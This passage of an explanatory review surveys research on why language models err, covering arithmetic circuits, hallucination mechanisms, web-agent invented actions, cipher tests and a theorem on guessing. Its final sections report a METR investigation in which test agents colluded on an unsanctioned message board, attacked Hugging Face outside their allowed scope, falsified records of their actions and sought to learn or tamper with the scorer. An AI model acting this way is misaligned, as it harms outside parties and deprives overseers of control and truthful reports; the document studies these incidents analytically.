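| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The model best at catching mismatches was also the worst at catching consistent mistakes, as we would expect if it relies on comparing the numbers.

The models accept the wrong sums even though they can add. All four gave the correct result every time when they had to complete the equation themselves. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models compute the sum too late for the consistency heads to use it. Probes could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in layers above those heads, except in Phi-3-Mini, where a probe had some success in the middle layers. Phi-3-Mini also caught the most consistent mistakes, which fits this explanation, although one model is weak evidence.

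Two interventions tested the account. The first gave six of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads the attention pattern from a solution with a mistake in the sum only. The model then caught many more of the consistent mistakes, while patching six random heads had no comparable effect. However, the intervention also multiplied the copied pattern by 3.1, so it shows that these heads can control the verdict when their attention pattern is strongly amplified. It is weaker evidence about how much they contribute when the model runs normally.

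The second intervention tests the timing more directly by adding the residual stream from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where a probe can read the correct sum, to the residual stream in layer 1, before the check takes place. Accuracy on consistent mistakes improved by around 81%, presumably percentage points, since it started at 12.4%. That would leave about 7% of pairs wrong. Making the model say "invalid" more often couldn't have produced this improvement, because the model also had to accept the correct solutions. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved significantly, but Llama-3.2-3B did not show the same pattern.

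Someone could have found this weakness by testing the models on a few consistent mistakes, without looking inside them. But the mechanism suggested where to look, and the timing account explains why a model that can add 5 and 8 accepts 16, which is puzzling from the outputs alone. This account covers only sums of two single-digit numbers, and it doesn't explain why the models catch some consistent mistakes and miss others.

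### Producing wrong sums

Models sometimes get the sum itself wrong, especially with larger numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked what procedure a model uses to complete a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly studied Meta's Llama3-8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token. With numbers up to 300, it gets about 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong.

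They began with activation patching, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. This circuit scored 0.96 for behavioural faithfulness, measured here by comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit when averages replace all activations outside the circuit.

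An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron *n* on the current prompt and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is a vector fixed by the weights. Some vectors raise the logits of particular numbers. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its vector favours the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a 5 in the tens place. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into types like these, counting a match if at least 60% of the prompts that activated a neuron most were ones the rule picked out. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", because no neuron does the subtraction and the neurons don't carry out steps in order.

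Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neurons each add 1 to the logits they favour:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | 5 in the tens place | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule is vague on its own, but only 158 satisfies all three. If the tens-place neuron fails to respond to this prompt, 158 and 168 tie with two rules each, and any small contribution from elsewhere can determine which one the network outputs.

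Ablation supports the account of correct answers. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts where that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

The evidence about errors is much weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They first tested whether the model erred because too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the correct answer too weakly.

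A slight difference between two averages doesn't show how many of the 50 errors have this cause. The comparison also omits the wrong answer. The model outputs 168 instead of 158 because 168 has the higher logit, so an explanation should show what raised 168's logit as well as what failed to raise 158's. The same neurons may be responsible for both, since any rule that 168 satisfies will support it. Measuring the difference in support for the two numbers would test this. Another test would be to check whether the heuristic neurons alone produce the same wrong number as the model, which is the error agreement that Zhang and colleagues measured.

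### Unbalanced parentheses

Language models also make mistakes in simple code. For example, a model completing `print(len(str(x` needs to produce three closing parentheses but may produce only two. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of error in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

They found that many attention heads and MLP neurons make predictions independently. Some, which they call sound mechanisms, promote the right token across a wide range of inputs. Others, the faulty mechanisms, are less reliable and often promote a wrong token. The model makes an error when the faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones. Unlike the comparison of averages for arithmetic, this account includes the support for the wrong answer.

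Rai and colleagues then built RASteer, a steering method that increases the contribution of the reliable components. It raised some models' accuracy on the task from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. Although these models had always failed at the task, they must already have contained components that could identify the right token on almost every prompt.

A successful repair doesn't show which components caused the error. Suppose the sound components add 4 to the logit of the right token and the faulty ones add 5 to the logit of a wrong one. Doubling the sound contributions fixes the answer (8 against 5), and so does halving the faulty ones (4 against 2.5). We could say that the sound components contributed too little or that the faulty ones contributed too much, and the success of either repair supports both descriptions equally.

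Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, not steering. The parentheses results don't refute this. Strengthening a model's reliable parts helps only if it has some, and a sound mechanism for closing parentheses only needs to count a few open ones.

### Invented facts

When a model confidently states a made-up fact, researchers call it a hallucination. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. By default, the model tends to decline questions about people it doesn't recognise. When it recognises a name, internal signals for a known name or answer suppress the signals that would lead it to decline. This may happen even if the model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact, and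 the model then produces a plausible guess.

They based this account on attribution graphs. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a separate network to imitate the model's MLP layers using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They named each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLP layers with these features, held the attention weights at the values from the original run, and added correction terms wherever the imitation fell short. With all this fixed, the input to a feature *t* is a sum of separate contributions, and the contribution from an earlier feature *s* is

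$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of *s* times the strength of the connection. The graph draws the contributions as arrows, and the researchers prune the ones that hardly affect the output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +5 by default and −7 from a "known name" feature. Its total input is −2, so it stays off and the model answers.

A graph describes the imitation, so the researchers have to test it on the original model by changing a feature's value and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Claude correctly answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a made-up name, it says it doesn't know. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude claimed that he plays chess.

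This is good evidence that suppressing the default can cause an invented answer, but it doesn't show how often invented answers arise this way without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues applied the account to one natural case, in which Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he didn't write, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. They also reported that, across all the kinds of prompts they tried, their graphs gave satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time. The graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another, and whatever the features fail to capture ends up in the correction terms. The account also covers only how one model comes to guess, and why training produces models that guess at all is a question for statistical work.

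### Web agents that name elements which do not exist

A web agent is a language model inside a program that shows it a web page, carries out the action it chooses, and shows it the result. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, a list of the available actions, and an instruction in capital letters not to choose anything else. Each action included a selector, a piece of text that identifies one element on the page. An action counted as invented if it wasn't on the list, which is an unusually clear standard for an error.

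Across 300 tasks, the model produced 2,071 actions and invented 32.6% of them. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. The most common invented elements had names like Search, Explore or Find. When the model's intermediate layers are read as if they were its output, the top word in the last few layers is often "Search", sometimes preceded by the Chinese word for it. The model appears to settle on a generally sensible strategy that this page doesn't allow.

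Aghzal and colleagues trained probes to tell invented actions from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it would score a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did even better just before the model wrote the selector.

They take this as evidence that the invented action is already determined before the model starts writing. But the probe might instead be detecting a property of the page, such as having few links relevant to the task, that makes an invented action more likely without determining it. They report no comparison with a classifier given only the prompt text, or with a probe on a randomised network.

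A probe also supplies a direction to steer with. Aghzal and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream **h**,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ points towards the valid side of the probe's boundary and α sets the strength. They also tried scaling the outputs of selected heads and MLP layers. "Corrected" is the share of invented actions that became valid, and "broken" is the share of valid actions that became invented:

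| Intervention | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18, α = 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17, α = 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Same, α = 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Same, α = 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Same, α = 40, with the action list in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Best scaling of heads and MLP layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |

So the 85% repair uses a probe from a later position than the one that predicts errors before the model writes anything. The correction rates for the original format are all multiples of 1/41, so the test probably covered only 41 invented actions, of which steering corrected 35.

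Steering breaks only 7% of valid actions, but this adds many errors because most actions are valid to begin with. At the rates in the study, 1,000 actions would include 326 invented ones. Steering would correct about 278 of them and leave 48, but it would also break about 47 valid actions. The total would fall to about 95, and steering would have caused half of those. A corrected action is one that appears on the list, but it may still not help with a task such as buying a Tesla.

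The result with the reformatted list is the strongest evidence against the idea that the direction represents invention as such. Aghzal and colleagues kept the tasks and selectors but presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format. Steering then corrected 58.1% of the invented actions, so the direction must partly depend on this particular prompt's layout.

#### Why localisation failed

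Earlier work on other hallucinations had found that MLP layers can override what attention heads copy from the text, much as faulty mechanisms override sound ones in the parentheses account. Aghzal and colleagues tested whether a few such components were responsible here. They amplified each MLP layer tenfold and added noise to each head, one at a time, on actions the model had got right. This produced invalid selectors, but many were nonsense strings such as "VA R-1000000000...", whereas the model's natural errors are well-formed names of things that aren't there. The interventions therefore reveal little about what causes the natural errors.

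Changing groups of components together did little better. The best of several dozen combinations, which tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of three MLP layers, corrected 9% of the invented actions. Changing the ten heads with the largest individual causal effects corrected at most 4.5%. Stronger changes mostly broke valid actions, in some cases all of them.

Finding the responsible part of the prompt was also difficult. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.325, compared with about 0.67 when the noise was in the task description. This suggests that the list matters, but it may contain dozens of elements, and the experiment doesn't show which of their properties leads the model to invent a search box. Restoring the original activations had the most effect in layer 27, the last of the model's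 28 layers, when most of the computation is already done.

The relevant part of the prompt varies from one action to the next. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector earlier, so it could recover the selector from its action history when the experimenters corrupted the list. In those cases, either the list or the history is sufficient, so ablating only one makes it look unimportant.

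#### Why matched comparisons failed

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are easy to make for the Mary and John sentences, where changing one word can be enough. A web agent's valid and invented actions usually come from different sites, tasks and histories, so swapping an activation between them changes many things at once.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs by taking the model's chosen action off the list and running the step again. The model invented an action in only 38% of these reruns. By the next step, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28.1% of the time, and the words on the two pages had an overlap score of 0.52, where 1 means identical, so later steps were useless for comparison.

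This objection is stronger against patching across several steps than within one. In the 38% of reruns that produced an invented action, the original and rerun prompts still share the same page and task and differ by only one item on the list. Removing that item shifts the position of everything after it, which makes patching awkward but not obviously impossible. A more serious problem is that these errors would occur on pages where the model normally finds a valid action, so they may have a different cause from the errors it makes when nothing has been removed.

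The researchers also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into a large set of features, much like the one behind attribution graphs. This autoencoder had learned 131,072 features from activations on ordinary text. The features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to either. Features learned from text may not include one for "this page has no search box".

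### Predicting, repairing and explaining

The web-agent probe predicts errors without explaining them, and steering can correct errors without revealing what caused them. Steering also did harm in 7% of the cases that were correct without it. Aghzal and colleagues call their results a partial explanation. They use "explain" to cover both understanding a model's internals and using that understanding to improve its performance, which makes it easy to count a successful repair as an explanation.

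Steering reveals a cause in the interventionist sense, because shifting the activations changes the action. This answers one question about what would have happened if things had been different, but a person who wants to know why the agent looked for a search box on CarMax needs answers to others, such as whether it would have done so if the "Shop" link had been more prominent. An engineer who only wants fewer invented actions may not care about those questions, and could also have the program reject any action that isn't on the list and ask the model again.

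*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating where a model appears to store a fact does little to show where to edit it. Earlier researchers had corrupted the name of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, restored activations one layer at a time, and treated the layers that brought back "Paris" as the place where the model stores the fact. They then edited the weights there. But the strength of this evidence for a layer barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. This is possible because a change anywhere along the path from the question to the answer can override what the model would otherwise have output.

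The later cases are mixed. For web agents, the heads with the largest individual causal effects were poor targets for intervention. Scaling all the heads in a layer chosen only because it differed most between valid and invented actions worked better, but still badly. For parentheses, identifying the reliable components led directly to a working repair. Bertolazzi and colleagues had to know where the model computes the sum and where it checks the solution, because their repair carries information from one place to the other. They therefore needed to understand how the parts interact, as well as which locations were important.

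Bertolazzi and colleagues added the result only in layer 1 or 2. A stricter test of their explanation would also add it after the layers with the consistency heads. If the result normally arrives too late for the check, adding it there should help much less than adding it before those layers. If the later addition worked just as well, the repair would still be useful, but the timing explanation would be wrong.

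## Studying errors from inputs and outputs alone

Patching a head or steering the residual stream requires the model's weights, and companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private. Outsiders can prompt these models and read their replies, but they can't see the activations. They can still learn a great deal about the models' errors by sorting them into groups, changing one property of an input at a time, and predicting errors from how the models were trained.

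### Sorting errors into groups

A list of wrong answers is of little use until someone finds what they have in common. Suppose a network looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and misses 200 of 1,000 cases. A doctor notices that 180 of the 200 missed patients have no chest drain, the tube that hospitals use to treat the condition. Whether this pattern means anything depends on how many of all 1,000 patients have no drain. If 900 have none, the network misses 20% of the patients without a drain (180 of 900) and 20% of those with one (20 of 100). If only 300 have none, it misses 60% of them and about 3% of the others. The errors are the same either way, so the doctor has to count the correct answers too.

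Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues automated this work for images in *Domino* (2022). Their method uses a second network, such as CLIP, that turns pictures and phrases into vectors and places a picture close to phrases that describe it. The method groups pictures that have similar vectors and on which the tested model makes similar errors, then labels each group with a phrase whose vector lies nearby. It needs only outputs from the tested model, but it can't find a group whose pictures the second network gives dissimilar vectors.

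A description that fits the errors it came from may fail on new ones. Someone who tries 1,000 descriptions unrelated to the errors can expect about 50 to pass a statistical test at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can check a description by collecting new X-rays, sorting them by the description before running the network, and comparing the error rates. If the network still misses about 60% of the patients without a drain, the description predicts errors and how often they occur. This result doesn't show that the missing drain causes the errors, because patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

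Language models can now both write the descriptions and apply them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used this approach on a large scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and label them.

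The labels were not very reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and reported ten, but METR counted only three to six of these as real. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions, but it missed several that METR already knew about. The results also depended on how the criteria were worded. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under narrow criteria, and the figure rose to about 50% under looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring. Labels like these are useful for deciding which transcripts to read, but anyone who wants to report a frequency should check a random sample by hand.

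### Changing one property at a time

To test whether the drain itself affects the network's answers, a researcher could paint it out of an X-ray, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and run the network on both versions. Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, the network is right on both versions 60 times, wrong on both 10 times, right only with the drain 25 times, and right only without it 5 times. Removing the drain then lowers accuracy from 85% to 65%. The results for each pair are also worth reporting, because the overall accuracies don't show that removing the drain helped on five X-rays.

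It is difficult to change only one thing about an input. Painting out the drain, for example, may leave a smudge that the network may respond to. This is why, when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that named the recipient a second time, they also tried a similar sentence that repeated the giver's name.

Ciphers allow cleaner comparisons than X-rays. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages, some with a shift of 13 and others with a shift of 2. Anyone who knows the procedure can decode either, but both models did much better with a shift of 13. GPT-4 recovered "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when the shift was 13, but produced "Well, if there isn't cake,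 to be it" when it was 2.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers. But a shift of 13 also leads to the same letter whether you move forwards or backwards, because the alphabet has 26 letters. A model that confuses the two directions will still decode a shift of 13 correctly but will fail on a shift of 2.

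This comparison alone can't rule that out, but GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of tasks without this quirk. For example, it correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, which moves each word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", but only 23% into a rare variant.

### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues identified these weaknesses by reasoning from the task developers train language models to do, predicting the next word of Internet text, rather than by collecting errors. They asked what a system shaped by that task should do badly. They compare this to explaining animals' abilities by their way of life. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food.

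They predicted that models would make more errors on rare tasks, and also when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. They expected improbable inputs to matter too, but less. The prediction about answers is surprising for a task like decoding, where probability should be irrelevant. They justify it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

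Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message. The first factor on the right should therefore be 0 for every other sentence, and the second shouldn't affect which sentence is most probable. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly 0. Suppose a model's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.001 for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 10,000 times as common in ordinary text. The product for the wrong sentence is then about 11 times as large, so the model outputs the wrong sentence.

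To test whether GPT-4 is more accurate when the correct output is more probable, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length in letters and tokens ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those sentences to make a third, even less probable set. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most probable sentences but only 13% of the least probable. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, it got 97% and 53% right. Poor spelling doesn't explain the errors, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

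The wrong answers also fit the account. When the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The output is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with the message.

These results are impressive because McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before running the tests, which covered eleven tasks. However, they changed the prompts, not the training. Their experiments show that the probability of the answer affects accuracy. They infer that next-word training is responsible because reasoning about that training led them to expect the effect. A more direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often a certain cipher appears, and see whether their errors differ accordingly.

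They also do not claim that a model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule. They place their analysis at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. Davies and Khakzar explain that this level describes a system's goal as a transformation of inputs into outputs, and that the algorithm for carrying it out belongs to a separate level. The prediction about ciphers could therefore be correct whatever algorithm GPT-4 uses.

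### The same errors in a reasoning model

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If next-word training causes the errors, this extra training might remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on the September 2024 preview of o1.

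It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, where it scored about as well as on common ones. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Task frequency mattered again when the tasks were harder. The model o1 did about equally well at sorting words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order, which is the rarer task. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", o1 did substantially better on alphabetical order.

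OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but revealed how many tokens it contained, which gave McCoy and colleagues another way to measure difficulty. The model was right every time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the second letters, a difference in difficulty that they would have missed by measuring accuracy alone.

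McCoy and colleagues say these results are consistent with their approach, since o1's reasoning training explains the improvement and its next-word training explains the remaining weakness. That is plausible, but a bigger or smaller improvement would also have fit the approach, so the result supports it less than the original predictions did. The percentages also come from a model that is now two years old. Newer models may decode these ciphers perfectly, but that would not refute the claim, which is only about which cases are harder when models still make errors.

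The o1 study also shows that experiments on inputs can leave the cause of an error undecided. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 might drift towards common text while writing each step, or that it might consider several chains of thought and favour one that leads to a common answer. Either would lower accuracy on improbable sentences, and both could occur.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested other models on ciphers with all 25 possible shifts and answers at five levels of probability. They found that the answer's probability affects models that write out their steps. This makes the first suggestion more likely for o1, but doesn't rule out the second. Williams and colleagues describe such uncertainty about a model's algorithm as a common reason to study its internals.

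### Why models guess

When the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce an argument about training. Like McCoy and colleagues, they ask which errors to expect from training, but they answer with a theorem.

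The theorem relates writing true statements to recognising them. For example, the birthdays of 1,000 people might come up equally often in Internet text, always correctly. If we ignore leap years, each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people it treats all 365 dates as equally likely. If it writes a statement about a random person's birthday, it will be wrong 19.9% of the time, which is 200/1,000 × 364/365.

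The same model can also judge statements. In a test where half of the statements are true and half are false, the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/364,000. It accepts the 800 birthdays it has learned, each of which has a probability of 1/1,000. It rejects everything else, because each date for the other 200 people has a probability of only 1/365,000. So it wrongly rejects 200 of the 1,000 true statements and makes no mistakes on the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%, about half the rate at which it generates false statements.

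Kalai and colleagues prove that something similar holds for any model trained on error-free text. If err is the share of falsehoods among the statements it writes, and err_judge is its error rate on the test, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{false}}} - \delta.$$

Here $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ are the numbers of true and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the text that those statements make up. In the example both are 80%, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a limit of 20% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%, and the actual rate of 19.9% is just above it.

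The two ways to fail the test show why this works. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement more than the threshold probability, so it will sometimes write it. If the model rejects true statements, the probability they should have had must go elsewhere. Unless δ is large, that probability doesn't go to the statements the model accepts, and because false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of it goes to false ones.

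A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is large, and Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucinations are inevitable. But pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to match a large body of text, which pushes δ towards 0. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would bring the model closer to the text. So a model that has only been pretrained should state falsehoods wherever it can't tell true from false.

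#### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations that occur only once to estimate how much remains unseen. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the result that didn't include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

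The full result is weaker than "at least 20%" suggests. With *N* training examples and a share *s* of facts that appear once, the limit for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. If *s* is 20% and δ is 0, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18%, but a million guarantee less than 8%. The theorem is informative about models trained on very large collections of text, and says little about small ones.

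Some false statements come from a model's limitations rather than from a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues mention old language models that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same words beginning with "He". If the two openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, because the first word isn't part of the input the model uses for this prediction.

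DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, possibly because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, writes the letters out one by one and counts correctly.

#### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, often partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models still guess because of how researchers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong.

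They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

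This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It proves that guessing is the best policy for scoring well on such tests, but it doesn't measure how strongly the tests influence what developers train models to do, or how much different scoring would reduce the guessing. One could find out by further training two copies of a pretrained model in the same way, except for the penalty for wrong answers, and comparing how often they invent birthdays.

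### Causes that come before the network

An error can also be explained by how a network was trained and tested, rather than by its internals or its inputs and outputs. Kalai and colleagues explain why language models state false birthdays by citing the training text, the pretraining objective and the way tests are scored, all of which existed before the trained network did. Their explanation is neither mechanistic nor behavioural, because it names no internal part and does more than relate inputs to outputs.

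Training affects a model's answer only by setting its weights, so an explanation based on training and a mechanistic one could both be true of the same invented answer. For example, rewards for guessing may be one reason why a model's default refusal is too easily suppressed, as it was in Claude 3.5 Haiku by signals for a familiar name. A developer could act on either explanation, by changing the training or by intervening on those signals.

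Behavioural and mechanistic explanations answer different questions. The theorem can help explain why DeepSeek-V3 invents birthdays and roughly how often a model like it should do so, but not why it answered "03-07" on one attempt and "15-06" on another. Because the theorem makes no assumptions about a model's architecture, it applies very widely, but confirming its predictions wouldn't favour any particular mechanism.

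Explanations based on how a model was trained also let researchers predict errors before anyone has observed them or examined the model's internals. Someone who knew only how often each person's birthday appears in the training text could say which ones a model would probably get wrong. Researchers learned more about the computation behind an answer from the arithmetic circuits in the previous section, but they needed a trained model and a list of its answers to find those circuits.

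### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever evidence exists. The agents METR studied were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a target program using one specified weakness. Their instructions ruled out other approaches, so they erred by the test's own standard when they attacked an outside company. The Decoder reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days to investigate this and other questions.

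Their two main sources were transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought, and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents, which were supposedly isolated from one another, used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Many agents had realised that their task was impossible and had already found another way to produce the answer the scorer would look for. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so on METR's reading, a false belief about the scorer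 contributed to the attack.

To estimate how common this motive was, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model could give an agent several labels, and it labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

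METR warns that it had no time to check these labels in detail, and that the two main motives were often hard to separate, because records of other attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked. The 100 agents also weren't a random sample of the 700. It is fairly safe to conclude that interest in the scorer was widespread. It is reasonable, but much less certain, to conclude that this interest was the main motive.

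Some of the agents' actions support METR's conclusion. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ended soon after, so it may have run out of budget.

The data also have the same gap as a list of missed X-rays that leaves out the correctly diagnosed ones. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and OpenAI selected the transcripts largely by searching for agents that had used the message board. So METR could describe what those agents had in common, but couldn't calculate how much an impossible task raises the chance that an agent will cheat.

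Training was outside the agreed scope, although METR had earlier called for investigations to examine how such motives arise from training, according to The Decoder. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain situations. This might explain why so many agents followed requests from the message board, but METR couldn't investigate it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

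METR's conclusion about motives depends heavily on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. Chains of thought are outputs, so reading them doesn't require access to a model's activations. They are also inputs, because a language model processes the text it has already written to produce each new token. If a model writes that the first letter of a decoded message is S, this can affect every later step. Written reasoning can therefore help cause an answer, and a researcher can test this by changing a step and letting the model continue from there.

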